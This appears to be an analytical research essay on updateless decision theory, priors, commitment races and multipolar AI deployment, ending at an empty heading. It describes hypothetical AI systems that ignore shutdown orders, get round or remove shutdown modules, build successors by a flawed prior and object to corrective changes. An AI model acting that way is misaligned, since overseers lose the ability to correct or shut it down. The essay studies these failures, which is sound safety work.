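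Waiting also has value, because an agent that thinks longer will choose a better policy. Suppose another week of thought would improve Alice's results by 0.05 per encounter, but there is a 10% chance that a rival will commit to always daring during that week, after which she will get −1 against that rival instead of 0. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 and an expected gain of at most 0.05, so she commits now, knowing that she is poorly informed. Her rival can make the same calculation, and if both commit to daring, they crash. Kokotajlo warned that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and letting it modify itself might be a case where early commitments end in disaster.

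Macé and colleagues apply this to updatelessness itself. An agent that others know to be updateless has an advantage over an updateful one, so early AGI systems might hurry to become updateless, perhaps before they have thought of some relevant possibilities. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists among decision theory's open problems that commitment races extend into "logical time", the order in which one agent's reasoning depends on another's. If a sophisticated agent works out a simple agent's policy and adapts to it, the simple agent has in effect moved first, even if it started later, so thinking less can be an advantage.

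*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) is more optimistic. It argues that a civilization could lock itself into resisting threats before it simulates any dangerous system. Threatening it would then gain the other side nothing, because carrying out the threat would only bring retaliation. The post concedes that this commitment alone does not solve commitment races. A race also needs participants who yield whenever yielding benefits them. People often retaliate even when it hurts them, and rivals would gain less by committing first against a system that had absorbed this habit from human writing. But the system would also be bound by a policy that nobody had chosen for the purpose.

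A system with no rivals can still commit too soon. In his defense of open-minded updatelessness, Demski responds to a critic who says that any agent that updates has an incentive to make itself updateless. He replies that a broad prior is "dumb enough that it'll probably self-modify out of ignorance". For example, a system at an early stage of reasoning might put *p* at 0.01, so that binding itself to always dare would seem to be worth −0.1 instead of −1. If it commits, and more thought would have raised its credence to 0.20, it is bound to a policy that it would then have valued at −2.

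*Understanding Trust* describes a related difficulty for agents that are still working out the consequences of their beliefs. Such an agent's initial credences can be almost anything, because it has not had time to make them coherent. Demski and colleagues therefore doubt that it should always follow the commitments it would have made at the start. The tiling theorems don't rule out this problem, because an agent whose poor prior makes it doubt its own other choices, as in the experiment with $10 and $20, violates their assumptions and has a reason to modify itself.

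### What a later self correlates with

Finnveden has a different objection, which would apply even if the system's credences were excellent. He concludes that an evidential agent, which counts its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, would not turn itself into an ordinary updateless agent.

In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each successor can be either a program that never pays or an updateless evidential agent. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either. She thinks that two updateless agents, if both exist, will almost certainly act alike. But she thinks her own choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do.

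An updateless successor would pay. Under Alice's prior, paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, and refusing is worth about $0, since Bob's updateless agent would then refuse too. But Alice is choosing between successors, and her choice doesn't affect what Bob's side does. If she deploys the updateless agent, she expects $4. If she deploys the program that never pays, she still expects $5 from Bob's side and saves the dollar, so she deploys that program.

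Finnveden assumes that neither side can observe or predict the other. Under this assumption, an evidential agent wants its successor to benefit the agents that correlated with the parent when the parent made its choice, not those that correlate with the successor later. Finnveden says that deploying the updateless agent would be much better if the two sides could see each other's choices.

He raised the objection in a comment on Demski's defense, arguing that updateless evidential agents would probably want to modify themselves too. Demski answered that every tiling result depends on assumptions. The assumption needed here is that a later decision correlates with the same things as an earlier act that would have forced it. Demski regards the difference between deciding later and forcing the decision earlier as a matter of how the agent reaches its policy, which a fair environment ignores.

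Finnveden agreed that this assumption would defeat his counterexample, but thought it too strong for practical use. He described a person who programs an early AI to take some action, and the superintelligence that the AI becomes, which decides on the same action 1,000 years later using a computer the size of a planet. The person's choice would probably correlate with the choices of other humans and evolved species, while the superintelligence's would probably correlate with those of other superintelligences. Demski replied that theorems with such assumptions are sanity checks, and that it would be a success if an updateless agent chose a reasonable successor when the assumptions fail.

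The second assumption of the third theorem fails in Alice and Bob's case, because Alice values a refusal at $5 if she forces it by deploying the program, but at about $0 if an updateless successor chooses it. An agent like Alice would therefore lock in a view of which agents it resembled at time 0, and so whom its successor should help, as well as its credences about strangers. Finnveden thinks this view need not be locked in completely, because the successor would have reason to seek evidence about which agents its parent was correlated with.

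### Can current models reason this way?

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and others published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some are about what a given decision theory recommends, and others are about what the model itself would do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) credit Oesterheld and others with first finding that more capable models tend to favor evidential decision theory. They also note that Anthropic found the same when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

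That trend is weak evidence about updatelessness. An evidential agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once it has seen heads. In a discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about that model's documentation, Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with the evidential answer. Only two clearly separated ordinary evidential reasoning from the updateless kind. Cooper had set aside 16 other questions because the answers could reflect something besides decision theory. One was whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training program will make an agent reason more causally. The model said no all four times, which counts as the causal answer but could just as well reflect a view about assistants' obligations to their users.

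Kundu and colleagues tested behavior directly by having nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and often reasoned that the other player was a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

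To explain the pattern, Kundu and colleagues define *b* as one player's probability that the other will switch strategies if it does. When *b* is 0, their account reduces to standard game theory. When *b* is 1, the players are exact copies and choose the strategy that is best if both follow it. In the game between Alice's and Bob's successors, paying would be worth 10*b* − 1 dollars to a player who reasons this way, so it should pay if *b* is above 0.1.

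The models' estimates of similarity were easy to influence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, and some models cooperated more after being told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity for themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. If a system went updateless with an inflated estimate, it could keep making sacrifices for agents that would never have helped it.

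These games test whether a model connects its choice with another player's, which is only part of reasoning about commitment. The models had no chance to bind their later selves or to weigh a possibility they knew had not happened. Several were also among their developers' smaller models. It remains hard to say when a system would become updateless on its own, and therefore which credences it would lock in.

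### How far are the credences the system's own?

Designers who leave the prior to the system still influence that prior. They choose the training text, the rewards, and how long the system can think before it acts. They may also decide when it first gets the power to alter its own code or make binding agreements, and so when its time 0 can occur. The earlier they give it that power, the more branches stay open, but the less time the system has to correct its mistakes.

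This influence could account for most of Alice's credence. She can't learn anything about *p* from her own encounters while she is still swerving, so her credence has to come from elsewhere. Suppose training text left her with a credence of 0.20, and her designers then trained her on documents that implied 0.02. Her credence of 0.12 might be just a value between the two that neither the designers nor the writers of the text believed.

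## How do designers' mistakes spread through what the system does?

Whoever supplies an updateless system's prior will get parts of it wrong. Some of those mistakes fade as evidence comes in, as they would in an updateful system, but others never do. Whether a mistake fades depends on whether the system's actions in one branch change what happens in another.

### When evidence corrects the prior

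An updateless agent can split the value of a policy π according to what it might observe:

E(*u* | π) = Σₒ *P*(*o* | π) × E(*u* | π, *o*).

Suppose the agent considers a different act at one observation, *o*₁, and keeps the rest of its policy fixed. If the new act changes neither the probability of any observation nor the expected utility at the others, only E(*u* | π, *o*₁) changes in the sum. The agent multiplies this term by the same *P*(*o*₁) whichever act it considers, so it picks the act with the highest expected utility given *o*₁, as an updateful agent would. Demski and colleagues state this condition and note that Dai had found similar ones in 2009.

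For example, an updateless system might sell collision insurance at prices that don't affect how anyone drives. Its designers give a credence of 0.9 to the hypothesis that 2% of drivers are crazy and 0.1 to the hypothesis that 20% are, when the truth is 20%. The system then observes 20 drivers, four of whom are crazy. The price it charges after seeing that record matters only in branches where it sees that record, and its prior gives about 43 times as much weight to those branches under the 20% hypothesis as under the 2% hypothesis. The system therefore charges nearly the right price, although its prior is still wrong.

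Now suppose the branches interact. Choosing one act over another at *o*₁ gains *g*₁ there but loses *g*₂ at *o*₂. The agent should choose it if *P*(*o*₁) × *g*₁ is greater than *P*(*o*₂) × *g*₂, that is, if the prior odds of *o*₁ against *o*₂ exceed *g*₂/*g*₁. In counterfactual mugging, refusing to pay gains $10 on heads (*g*₁) and loses $100 on tails (*g*₂), so the agent refuses only if its prior odds on heads are greater than 10 to 1, and seeing heads does not change those odds.

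Suppose the coin is fair but the designers wrote in 0.95 for heads. Those are odds of 19 to 1, so the system refuses and gives up an expected $45 each time it plays. If instead the coin lands heads 95% of the time and the designers assumed it was fair, the system pays and loses $4.50 on average. Writing 0.6 for a fair coin would have done no harm, because odds of 1.5 to 1 are far below the threshold.

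The critic in Demski's defense of open-minded updatelessness sees no problem when an updateless agent departs from what its evidence recommends, because it does so only for a good reason, namely an effect on another branch. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is good only if the prior describes reality.

### Wrong weights in Chicken

Let *r* be the true share of crazy drivers among Alice's opponents. With the payoffs from Macé and colleagues, always daring gives her −10*r* per encounter on average, and swerving when dared gives her −1. If her prior leads her to dare when *r* is above 0.1, she loses 10*r* − 1 per encounter compared with swerving. If it leads her to swerve when *r* is below 0.1, she loses 1 − 10*r* compared with daring.

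| True share *r* | Worth of always daring | Worth of swerving when dared | Loss from following the worse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 (by swerving) |
| 0.02 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.8 (by swerving) |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 (by swerving) |
| 0.20 | −2 | −1 | 1 (by daring) |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1 | 4 (by daring) |
| 1 | −10 | −1 | 9 (by daring) |

The table does not include the value of the prior. If the true probability is 0.20, a prior of 0.09 is as harmful as one of 0.001, because both lead her to dare.

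The threshold of 0.1 already reflects that wrongly daring can lose up to 9 and wrongly swerving at most 1, so designers don't need to have the system swerve whenever they are in doubt. Suppose they are 95% sure that *r* is 0.02 and 5% sure that every opponent is crazy. Daring has an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 and swerving has one of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so they should still have it dare.

The errors also differ in how easily outsiders could notice them. If *r* is 0.20, an Alice who dares will have about 200 collisions in a thousand encounters, and somebody will investigate. An Alice who swerves needlessly has no collisions, and because every opponent dares her, her swerving looks like reasonable caution around reckless drivers.

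If Alice's prior fixes *r* at 0.02 for every new opponent, she never learns. Suppose instead that her prior treats *r* as unknown and that her policy may depend on earlier encounters. If she uses the insurance system's prior, with a credence of 0.9 that *r* is 0.02 and 0.1 that it is 0.20, the average is 0.038, so she dares at first. She should start swerving once her record would raise the credence in 0.20 above 4/9, because the average then exceeds 0.1.

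Each crazy driver multiplies the odds on the higher share by 10, and each normal one multiplies them by about 0.82. If either of the first two opponents is crazy, Alice switches to swerving at once. Otherwise she needs to meet two, and two are enough if they come within the first 14 encounters. When *r* really is 0.20, she has switched by then in about 82% of cases. (This rule looks at one encounter at a time. If she also counted what she learns by daring, she would persist a little longer.)

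Learning can also cause a mistake. When *r* is really 0.02, bad luck makes her switch within 14 encounters about 6% of the time. After that, every opponent dares her, she learns nothing more about *r*, and she loses 0.8 in every encounter from then on.

The repair also depends on what her opponents respond to. The calculation assumes that each normal opponent meets her once and foresees what she will do given her actual record. Normal opponents might instead respond to how often she would dare across all the records she might have had, as Omega does in one version of Demski and colleagues' game with a biased coin. If they did, swerving after a bad record would encourage them to dare her after good records too, which would cause collisions. Her best policy would then be to dare whatever the record, which has an expected value of −0.38 under the prior. If *r* is 0.20, she would still lose 1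 per encounter, as she did with the fixed figure of 0.02.

A normal opponent who expects to meet her many times could accept one collision on purpose to make her think he is crazy and give way from then on. Designers who let her learn from collisions must therefore ask who could benefit from causing them.

### Worlds that should not be there

A prior can also give weight to a world that does not exist. In Demski's example, the prior gives the agent an even chance of being on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake, and they reward any agent whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do, apart from pursuing the reward itself. An updateless agent with this prior refuses Omega on Earth if the lizards' reward is large enough.

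Lizard World can change the agent's decision even if it is unlikely. Let ℓ be its prior probability and *L* the reward. Paying Omega is worth $45 on Earth, so the agent refuses if ℓ × *L* is greater than 45 × (1 − ℓ). At even odds, any reward above $45 is enough. If ℓ is one in a thousand, the reward has to exceed $44,955, and if it is one in a million, about $45 million. Unless the designers cap utility, a broad prior can easily contain worlds with rewards that large.

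No-mega, who rewards those who would refuse Omega, distorts only the agent's dealings with Omega. The lizards' reward applies to every decision on which updateful and updateless agents would choose differently. To earn it, Alice would swerve whenever an opponent dared her, and the Alice in LessWrong's example would never carry out her threat against Bob. A single bad entry in the prior thus removes everything the designers hoped to gain by making the system updateless, even though the system can see that there are no lizards.

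Dai asked why this should be a special problem for updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might also assign a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Dai asked whether a reasonable prior would solve both problems by giving such gods a low probability.

Demski agreed that an updateful agent has a problem too, but gave reasons for thinking it milder. A hypothesis about heaven or hell includes predictions, so evidence can raise or lower its probability. Under a prior that favors simple hypotheses, such a hypothesis will mostly either make sensible predictions or be penalized for its complexity. People can also tell the agent that its estimates of value are wrong. An updateless agent uses only the starting probability, and telling it that its estimates are wrong doesn't lower that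 probability. A preference for simplicity doesn't clearly help either, because a hypothesis about lizards who reward behavior in many worlds at once doesn't need a long description that singles out Earth.

Dai's god is a hard case for this reply, because he does nothing before death that evidence could count against. An updateful agent can dismiss Lizard World by looking around, while an updateless agent sees the same things and keeps refusing Omega. Demski's argument therefore works for imaginary worlds that differ visibly from the real one, but the two kinds of agent are about equally vulnerable to imaginary worlds that don't.

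Another reader doubted that such worlds would have much effect, because for every world that rewards a behavior there may be another that punishes it, and the agent's behavior changes only if one side has more weight. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem but did not expect everything to cancel. He thought that if nobody had designed an updateless agent's broad prior with this problem in mind, the agent would still often respond more to worlds its makers would consider delusions than to what it knows about its own branch.

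Even if two imaginary worlds nearly cancel out, the remaining difference may change the agent's decision, because the stakes can be large. Suppose Lizard World, which rewards refusing, has a probability of 0.010, an anti-lizard world that rewards paying has 0.009, and each offers $50,000. Refusing Omega is worth 0.010 × $50,000 = $500. Paying is worth $450 from the anti-lizards plus about $44 on Earth, or $494. The agent refuses, although the two imaginary worlds differ in probability by only 0.001.

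Demski asks when an updateless agent would still learn. His criterion is that for every number *n*, there must be a time after which all of the agent's decisions maximize expected utility under the prior updated on its first *n* observations. The criterion fails when Omega visits every week over a single toss, because that toss connects the two branches forever. One way to satisfy the criterion is to limit how strongly the prior can connect different branches. The critic objects that unless reality limits those connections too, Demski is telling agents to be deluded.

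Demski concedes that reality doesn't rule out Lizard World. He compares his assumption to one that researchers make when they study how agents learn by exploring, namely that the environment contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this of the real world, but without it exploring may not be rational. He also suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many such connections at a time, which might automatically limit their number. But a few would be enough to do harm if the stakes were high.

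### Mistakes about what people value

Designers may be unsure what people want as well as how the world is, and may hope that the system will find out. An updateless system can do this in simple cases. The commenter cousin_it gave the example of two envelopes, one holding $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000. A long computation reveals which is which. If an updateless agent has time, it runs the computation and opens the right envelope. Otherwise it opens neither, since picking at random would lose it $4,950 on average. The agent can act on the computation's result because its choice after one result doesn't affect its payoff after the other.

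*Geometric UDT*, Demski's sequel to his defense of open-minded updatelessness, describes a case in which this fails. Before building a superintelligent system, its designers have narrowed human values down to two possibilities they consider equally likely, rainbows or puppies. If people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth 0. If people value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and one full of rainbows is worth 0. Within three seconds of being switched on, the system can tell which of the two people value.

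If people care only about their own world, finding out what they value is the best policy. It has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

But the hypotheses may also disagree about what should happen in the world where the other one is true. A hypothesis of this sort says that if people value puppies, they want puppies even in the world where people value rainbows. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors", a name he takes from a writer known as Diffractor. They affect the calculation as follows when each hypothesis cares about the other world exactly as much as its own:

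| Policy | Caring only about one's own world | Caring equally about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value in each world | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 0 | 95 |

If people value rainbows, always making rainbows now earns 100 in their own world and another 100 in the other. If they value puppies, it earns nothing, so its expected value is 0.5 × 200 = 100. Matching each world to its values still earns 95, because rainbow-lovers get nothing from the puppies in the other world, and puppy-lovers get nothing from the rainbows. The system therefore makes rainbows everywhere, even if it learns for certain within three seconds that people want puppies.

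This can happen even if the system cares only partly about the other world. If each hypothesis gives the other world a fraction *c* of the weight it gives its own, always making rainbows is worth 50 × (1 + *c*), which exceeds the 95 from matching when *c* is above 0.9. The threshold is the value of puppies divided by the value of rainbows, so it can be much lower. If a universe of puppies were worth only 10, matching would be worth 55, and the system would stop learning as soon as *c* passed 0.1.

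With complete caring, if the designers give rainbows a credence of 0.47 instead of 0.5, always making puppies is worth 0.53 × 180 = 95.4, matching is worth 94.7, and always making rainbows is worth 94. A three-percentage-point difference in their guess about human values therefore decides what fills the universe in both worlds, and no later discovery about people can change it.

Valuing things in a world that isn't real can make sense because, as Demski points out, a real world can contain good stand-ins for others. Somebody might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world inside the puppy world, and mathematics, if its statements are true or false, contains a description of both. Anyone who cares what happens in the abstract in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolve by simple rules, has values of this kind. Human values may be like that, so the designers can't safely give such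 hypotheses a probability of 0. Beliefs can produce the same effect without such values, for instance if Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies according to what it finds there.

Cousin_it objected that making rainbows is the right answer. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which universe people are in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. He thought the system seems to have gone wrong because the example leaves out that people want to settle the question by some good process rather than treat it as a gamble over fixed odds.

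Demski accepted this if the even odds are the best description of what people prefer. If the odds only reflect ignorance about what people truly value, he thought the system should serve those true values. Making rainbows when people love puppies would be an avoidable catastrophe, because the system can know which they love. His remedy is to have the hypotheses bargain over the policy, so that none loses everything.

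Cousin_it was unconvinced, and he is right about the arithmetic. Someone who really has this prior and cares equally about both worlds should want rainbows everywhere, just as someone who accepts Omega's terms should pay after heads. The puppy-lovers lose because of a gamble that looked good beforehand. The system's choice is a mistake only if the designers' odds were poor, or if people care less about other worlds than the hypotheses imply. Designers who merely guessed at both have made an error that looks like sound reasoning from inside the system.

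Demski believes the same analysis applies when the uncertainty is about which prior is correct. Designers who can't decide between their own credences and those in the training text might give the system both at even odds and expect it to work out which they would endorse. This fails if either prior, taken as true, implies anything about what the system should do in the branch where the other is correct.

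### Copies, successors and attempts at correction

A developer usually runs many copies of a system, and identical copies share their mistakes. If *r* is 0.20, a thousand copies of the Alice with the fixed figure of 0.02 lose a thousand units in every round of encounters. Pooling their records does not help, because her policy does not depend on them. Copies with the spread-out prior do gain from pooling. Fourteen cars could collect in one encounter each the evidence that a single car would need fourteen encounters to collect.

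Successors inherit the mistake because the system chooses them by its prior. Suppose the Alice who always puts the chance of a crazy opponent at 0.02 has met 100 opponents, 20 of them crazy, and her developer asks her to design the next model. By her prior, a successor that always dares is worth −0.2 per encounter and one that uses the observed 20% and swerves is worth −1. She designs the first, and would give up as much as 0.8 per encounter to avoid the second. An engineer reading the same log would choose the second.

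She has the same reason to object if the engineer proposes to change her own prior to 0.20. The tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues apply to a bad figure as well as a good one. The paper also describes corrigibility as a matter of trust, in which the system should be content to let people act as they choose, including when they modify it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the standard definition, on which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite the usual incentives to resist.

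One hope was that uncertainty about human values would make systems corrigible without any special code. Hadfield-Menell and others had shown in 2017 that a system that is unsure what people want can have an incentive to accept a human's instructions, since they carry information about it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested what happens to this incentive when the designers have made an error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework in which a human and a machine pursue a reward that only the human knows.)

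In his model, the human's values depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human recommends an action, and the system treats the recommendation as good evidence about θ. However, there is a 0.1 probability that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the system believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

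A system with the sign error takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because 2 + 52θ is greater than 1 for either value of θ. In 5% of cases the system has the error and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. Even with the best outcome in every other case, the total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05.

Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky path. The button makes no difference, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey the order to shut down. No instruction can help, because the system already has the right probabilities for θ but draws the wrong conclusions from them. The earlier theorems do not apply, since they assume that the system's updated beliefs about θ are correct.

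Carey says that, with trivial changes to the model, an erroneous prior would cause the same trouble. For instance, suppose the system has the correct reward function but too low a credence that θ is 1, and the human gives a random recommendation one time in 200. The safe action is better once the credence reaches 1/52. A human recommendation of that action multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 399, so the system still ignores the recommendation if its initial credence was below about 1 in 20,000.

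Carey's agents are updateful, so in a longer game a second recommendation could correct that system by multiplying the odds again, unless the designers had given θ = 1 a probability of exactly 0. An updateless system would respond the same way as long as its obedience had no effect on other branches. But suppose its prior gives a probability of 0.01 to a world whose inhabitants pay 10,000 to any system that would ignore shutdown orders on Earth. Under that prior, ignoring the orders is worth 100 in expectation, while obeying saves at most 50 or so, so the system ignores every order, however many the human gives.

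Designers can also override the system's judgment by hard-coding it to stop on command. This restores a good outcome in Carey's model. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the system starts the risky one anyway, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the system can find a way around the shutdown command, the faulty version will use it. A large reward for shutting down makes even the sound version shut down, which reduces the expected value to 0.

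Another remedy, utility indifference, gives the system the same expected utility for shutting down as for carrying on. This works when avoiding the button would slightly lower the system's expected utility, but fails when avoiding it would slightly raise it, for example because the system can use the button's hardware for something else.

Some safeguards rely on the system to detect its own errors, and the same errors can make these safeguards fail. In a proposal by Milli and others, the system follows the human's instructions for a trial period and takes over only if its model has predicted them accurately. Carey imagines a system that cannot tell two actions apart, a good one and a bad one. Each time the human chooses the good one, the system counts it as a successful prediction, and it then takes over and performs the bad one forever. If the good action was shutting down, the system will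 never obey a shutdown order again.

Human instructions can also be less informative than designers expect. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is the best one for two different goals, a system that sees a human take it can remain uncertain about the human's true goal, however rational it assumes the human to be. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how the problem could grow as systems modify themselves. A system that discards concepts it doesn't need for its reward, such as consent or deception, would then treat human corrections about them as noise. The paper does not claim to confirm this in deployed systems.

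Carey recommends a shutdown module that is small enough for engineers to verify and works even if the prior, the reward function and the system's list of possible actions are all wrong. The system would also need a small incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible, but he had not found one. His results on utility indifference also apply to a system that can remove the parts of itself that respond to the button, and he concludes that the method does not make systems preserve the button in the agents they build. The Alice who designs her own successor using the 0.02 in her prior would use the same 0.02 to judge whether any such module is worth keeping.

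## What happens when different developers choose different priors?

Alice can crash even if her prior accurately describes the strangers her designers studied, because another company may have built its own updateless system. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, models several developers who each release an agent to act for them from then on. Clifton assumes that every agent has exactly its developer's goals, so any bad result comes from how the agents interact.

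When different developers choose their agents' priors, releasing an agent is a move in a game between them. Even if the developers agree on what would count as a fair result, their agents may not reach it. Many different sets of agents could produce a fair result together, but an agent from one set may clash with an agent from another. Agents also need credences about each other's private information, and separate developers are unlikely to give their agents the same credences.

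In Clifton's example, an agent called Threatener uses a threat to demand resources from an agent called Target, which doesn't know whether Threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat. Suppose Target loses 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out. Target should then give in if its credence that the threat is binding is above 0.2. Threatener binds itself only if it expects Target to give in.

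Suppose Threatener thinks Target's credence is 0.3, but it is 0.05. Threatener binds itself. Target expects to lose 0.5 by refusing and 2 by giving in, so it refuses, and Threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. Target would have given in if they had shared a credence of 0.3, and Threatener would have made no threat if they had shared a credence of 0.05. They clash because the threshold of 0.2 lies between the two credences.

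More evidence may not bring such figures together. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses cases in which several models of another agent fit the data equally well. Alice is in this position because she cannot tell normal opponents from crazy ones as long as she gives way.

### Two updateless drivers

Suppose the driver coming toward Alice is Bob, an updateless system from another company. Both companies have studied human drivers and found that one in 50 dares whatever the other driver does. Each system therefore has a credence of 0.02 that its opponent is committed to daring, and 0.98 that it will foresee the system's policy and give way. Given these credences, always daring has an expected value of −0.2 and swerving when dared has an expected value of −1, so both always dare, and they crash and get −10 each.

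Each system calculated correctly when it accepted a 2% risk of meeting a committed driver, because the policy was worth that risk. But these two systems are certain to crash every time they meet.

The companies' research was also accurate when they did it, but it went out of date when the systems reached the road, because a system that always dares counts as crazy under the other system's prior. If such systems make up a share *s* of Alice's opponents and the rest are human, the true share of committed drivers is *s* + 0.02(1 − *s*). This passes 1/10 when *s* is about 0.08, so always daring is the worse policy if one in every 12 opponents is such a system.

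Having the same number in both priors doesn't help, because each prior treats its own system as the one to which others give way. Nor would the two systems accept the compromise of tossing a coin to decide who swerves, because the toss is worth −0.5 to each and each expects −0.2 from daring. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if both players of Chicken expect the other to swerve, neither will see a fair lottery as an improvement.

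*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but it might fear that a rival who saw this promise would exploit it by demanding more.

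### Would updateless agents avoid the problem?

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) responds to the view that superintelligent systems would avoid such conflicts simply by being updateless. Soto argues, as in his comment on Demski's defense, that there is no general rule for which updates are safe, so each agent has to rely on its own beliefs about its opponents. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt very different policies and fail to coordinate, much as agents with different ideas of fairness do. He had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on beliefs that let them coordinate.

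One reader replied that updateless agents should never get into commitment races, because an agent that learns of a rival's commitment can still do what it would have done without knowing. If the rival has committed to daring, the agent could dare back just often enough that the rival would have done better by cooperating. In Alice's game, the rival could have averaged −0.5 with a coin toss, and it does worse than that if Alice dares back more than one time in 20. At about that rate, Alice averages −1.45 per encounter, compared with −1 if she always yields.

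Soto agreed that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, but argued that it still has to choose beforehand which information to act on and can choose wrongly. The figures support him, since Alice's threat to dare back deters Bob only if his prior includes drivers who dare back. If it doesn't, he keeps daring and they crash one time in 20.

Her figure of one in 20 also assumes that a coin toss is a fair way to decide who goes first. If Bob thinks he is entitled to go first four times out of five, he will see her policy as bullying and punish her for it. The reader also suggested that agents could choose a joint policy by a shared rule for resolving conflicts. That would work if they agreed on the rule, but Soto doubts they will.

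### Choosing a prior for its effect

The companies' choice of priors has the same structure as the game of Chicken. Suppose chance decides who moves first, and a system that gives way when dared can foresee the other system's policy.

| Credence in Alice's prior | Credence in Bob's prior | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 | −1 |
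| 0.12 | 0.02 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose both companies believe the right figure is 0.12. If Alice's company publishes a prior of 0.02 first, Bob's company does best to keep 0.12, because Bob then gets −1 instead of −10. Alice gets 0 instead of −0.5, so her company gains by installing a number it thinks is false. But Alice now also dares strangers, and if 12% of them really are crazy, she averages −1.2 per encounter with a stranger instead of −1. If both companies publish 0.02 at the same time, their systems crash.

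Alice's company could get the same policy toward Bob honestly, by including in her prior how rival developers would react. But a false figure can also influence rivals who respond to what a system believes. For instance, Threatener and Target might agree to average their stated credences. If both truthfully say 0.3, Target gives in and loses 2. If Target says 0.05 instead, the average is 0.175, so Target would refuse, and Threatener has no reason to threaten it. Clifton warns about this incentive to understate. Threatener has the opposite incentive, and could restore the threat by saying 0.5.

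A system that copies its rival's beliefs is even easier to mislead. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors* recommends copying a rival's beliefs to stay competitive when nobody can tell whose prior is right. The post concerns AIs that gather money and power for their users, since these are useful for almost any goal. In its example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people have irreconcilable beliefs about which. If 60% of the solar panels people buy absorb green light, an AI whose user is undecided should put 60% of the user's panel budget into those panels. A user with a tenth of all panels will then produce a tenth of the energy whichever color the sun turns. In the same way, an AI that copied a rival's effective prior would stay competitive with that rival in every possible future.

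In the comments, one reader asked whether the AI should copy a rival that wasted its resources searching for a mathematical shortcut that probably doesn't exist. The reply was that if both waste the same share of their resources, neither gains an advantage over the other.

The reader then described a trick in which the rival finds a claim that nobody can check and that would help it in a war if true, then builds a successor that is nearly certain of the claim. Suppose the rival would win 90% of the time if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. At a credence of 0.1, both sides expect the rival to win 54% of the time, so the copying AI can hold out for about 46% of the resources. If the copying AI adopts the successor's credence of 0.95, it expects to lose 88% of the time and will settle for 12%.

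A defender of the idea answered that the AI should copy the beliefs the rival held before distorting them. The reader objected that the rival could hide those beliefs and pretend it had always held the new ones. The defender suggested tracing the beliefs back to whatever process produced the rival, but admitted that this picture was "pretty sketchy". Another proposal was to average the beliefs of several rivals, weighted by their current influence. Both measures were meant to last only until the AI could switch to a correct prior. An updateless system would make that switch only if its policy already provided for it, and otherwise it could go on accepting the 12% indefinitely.

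### Agreeing on priors beforehand

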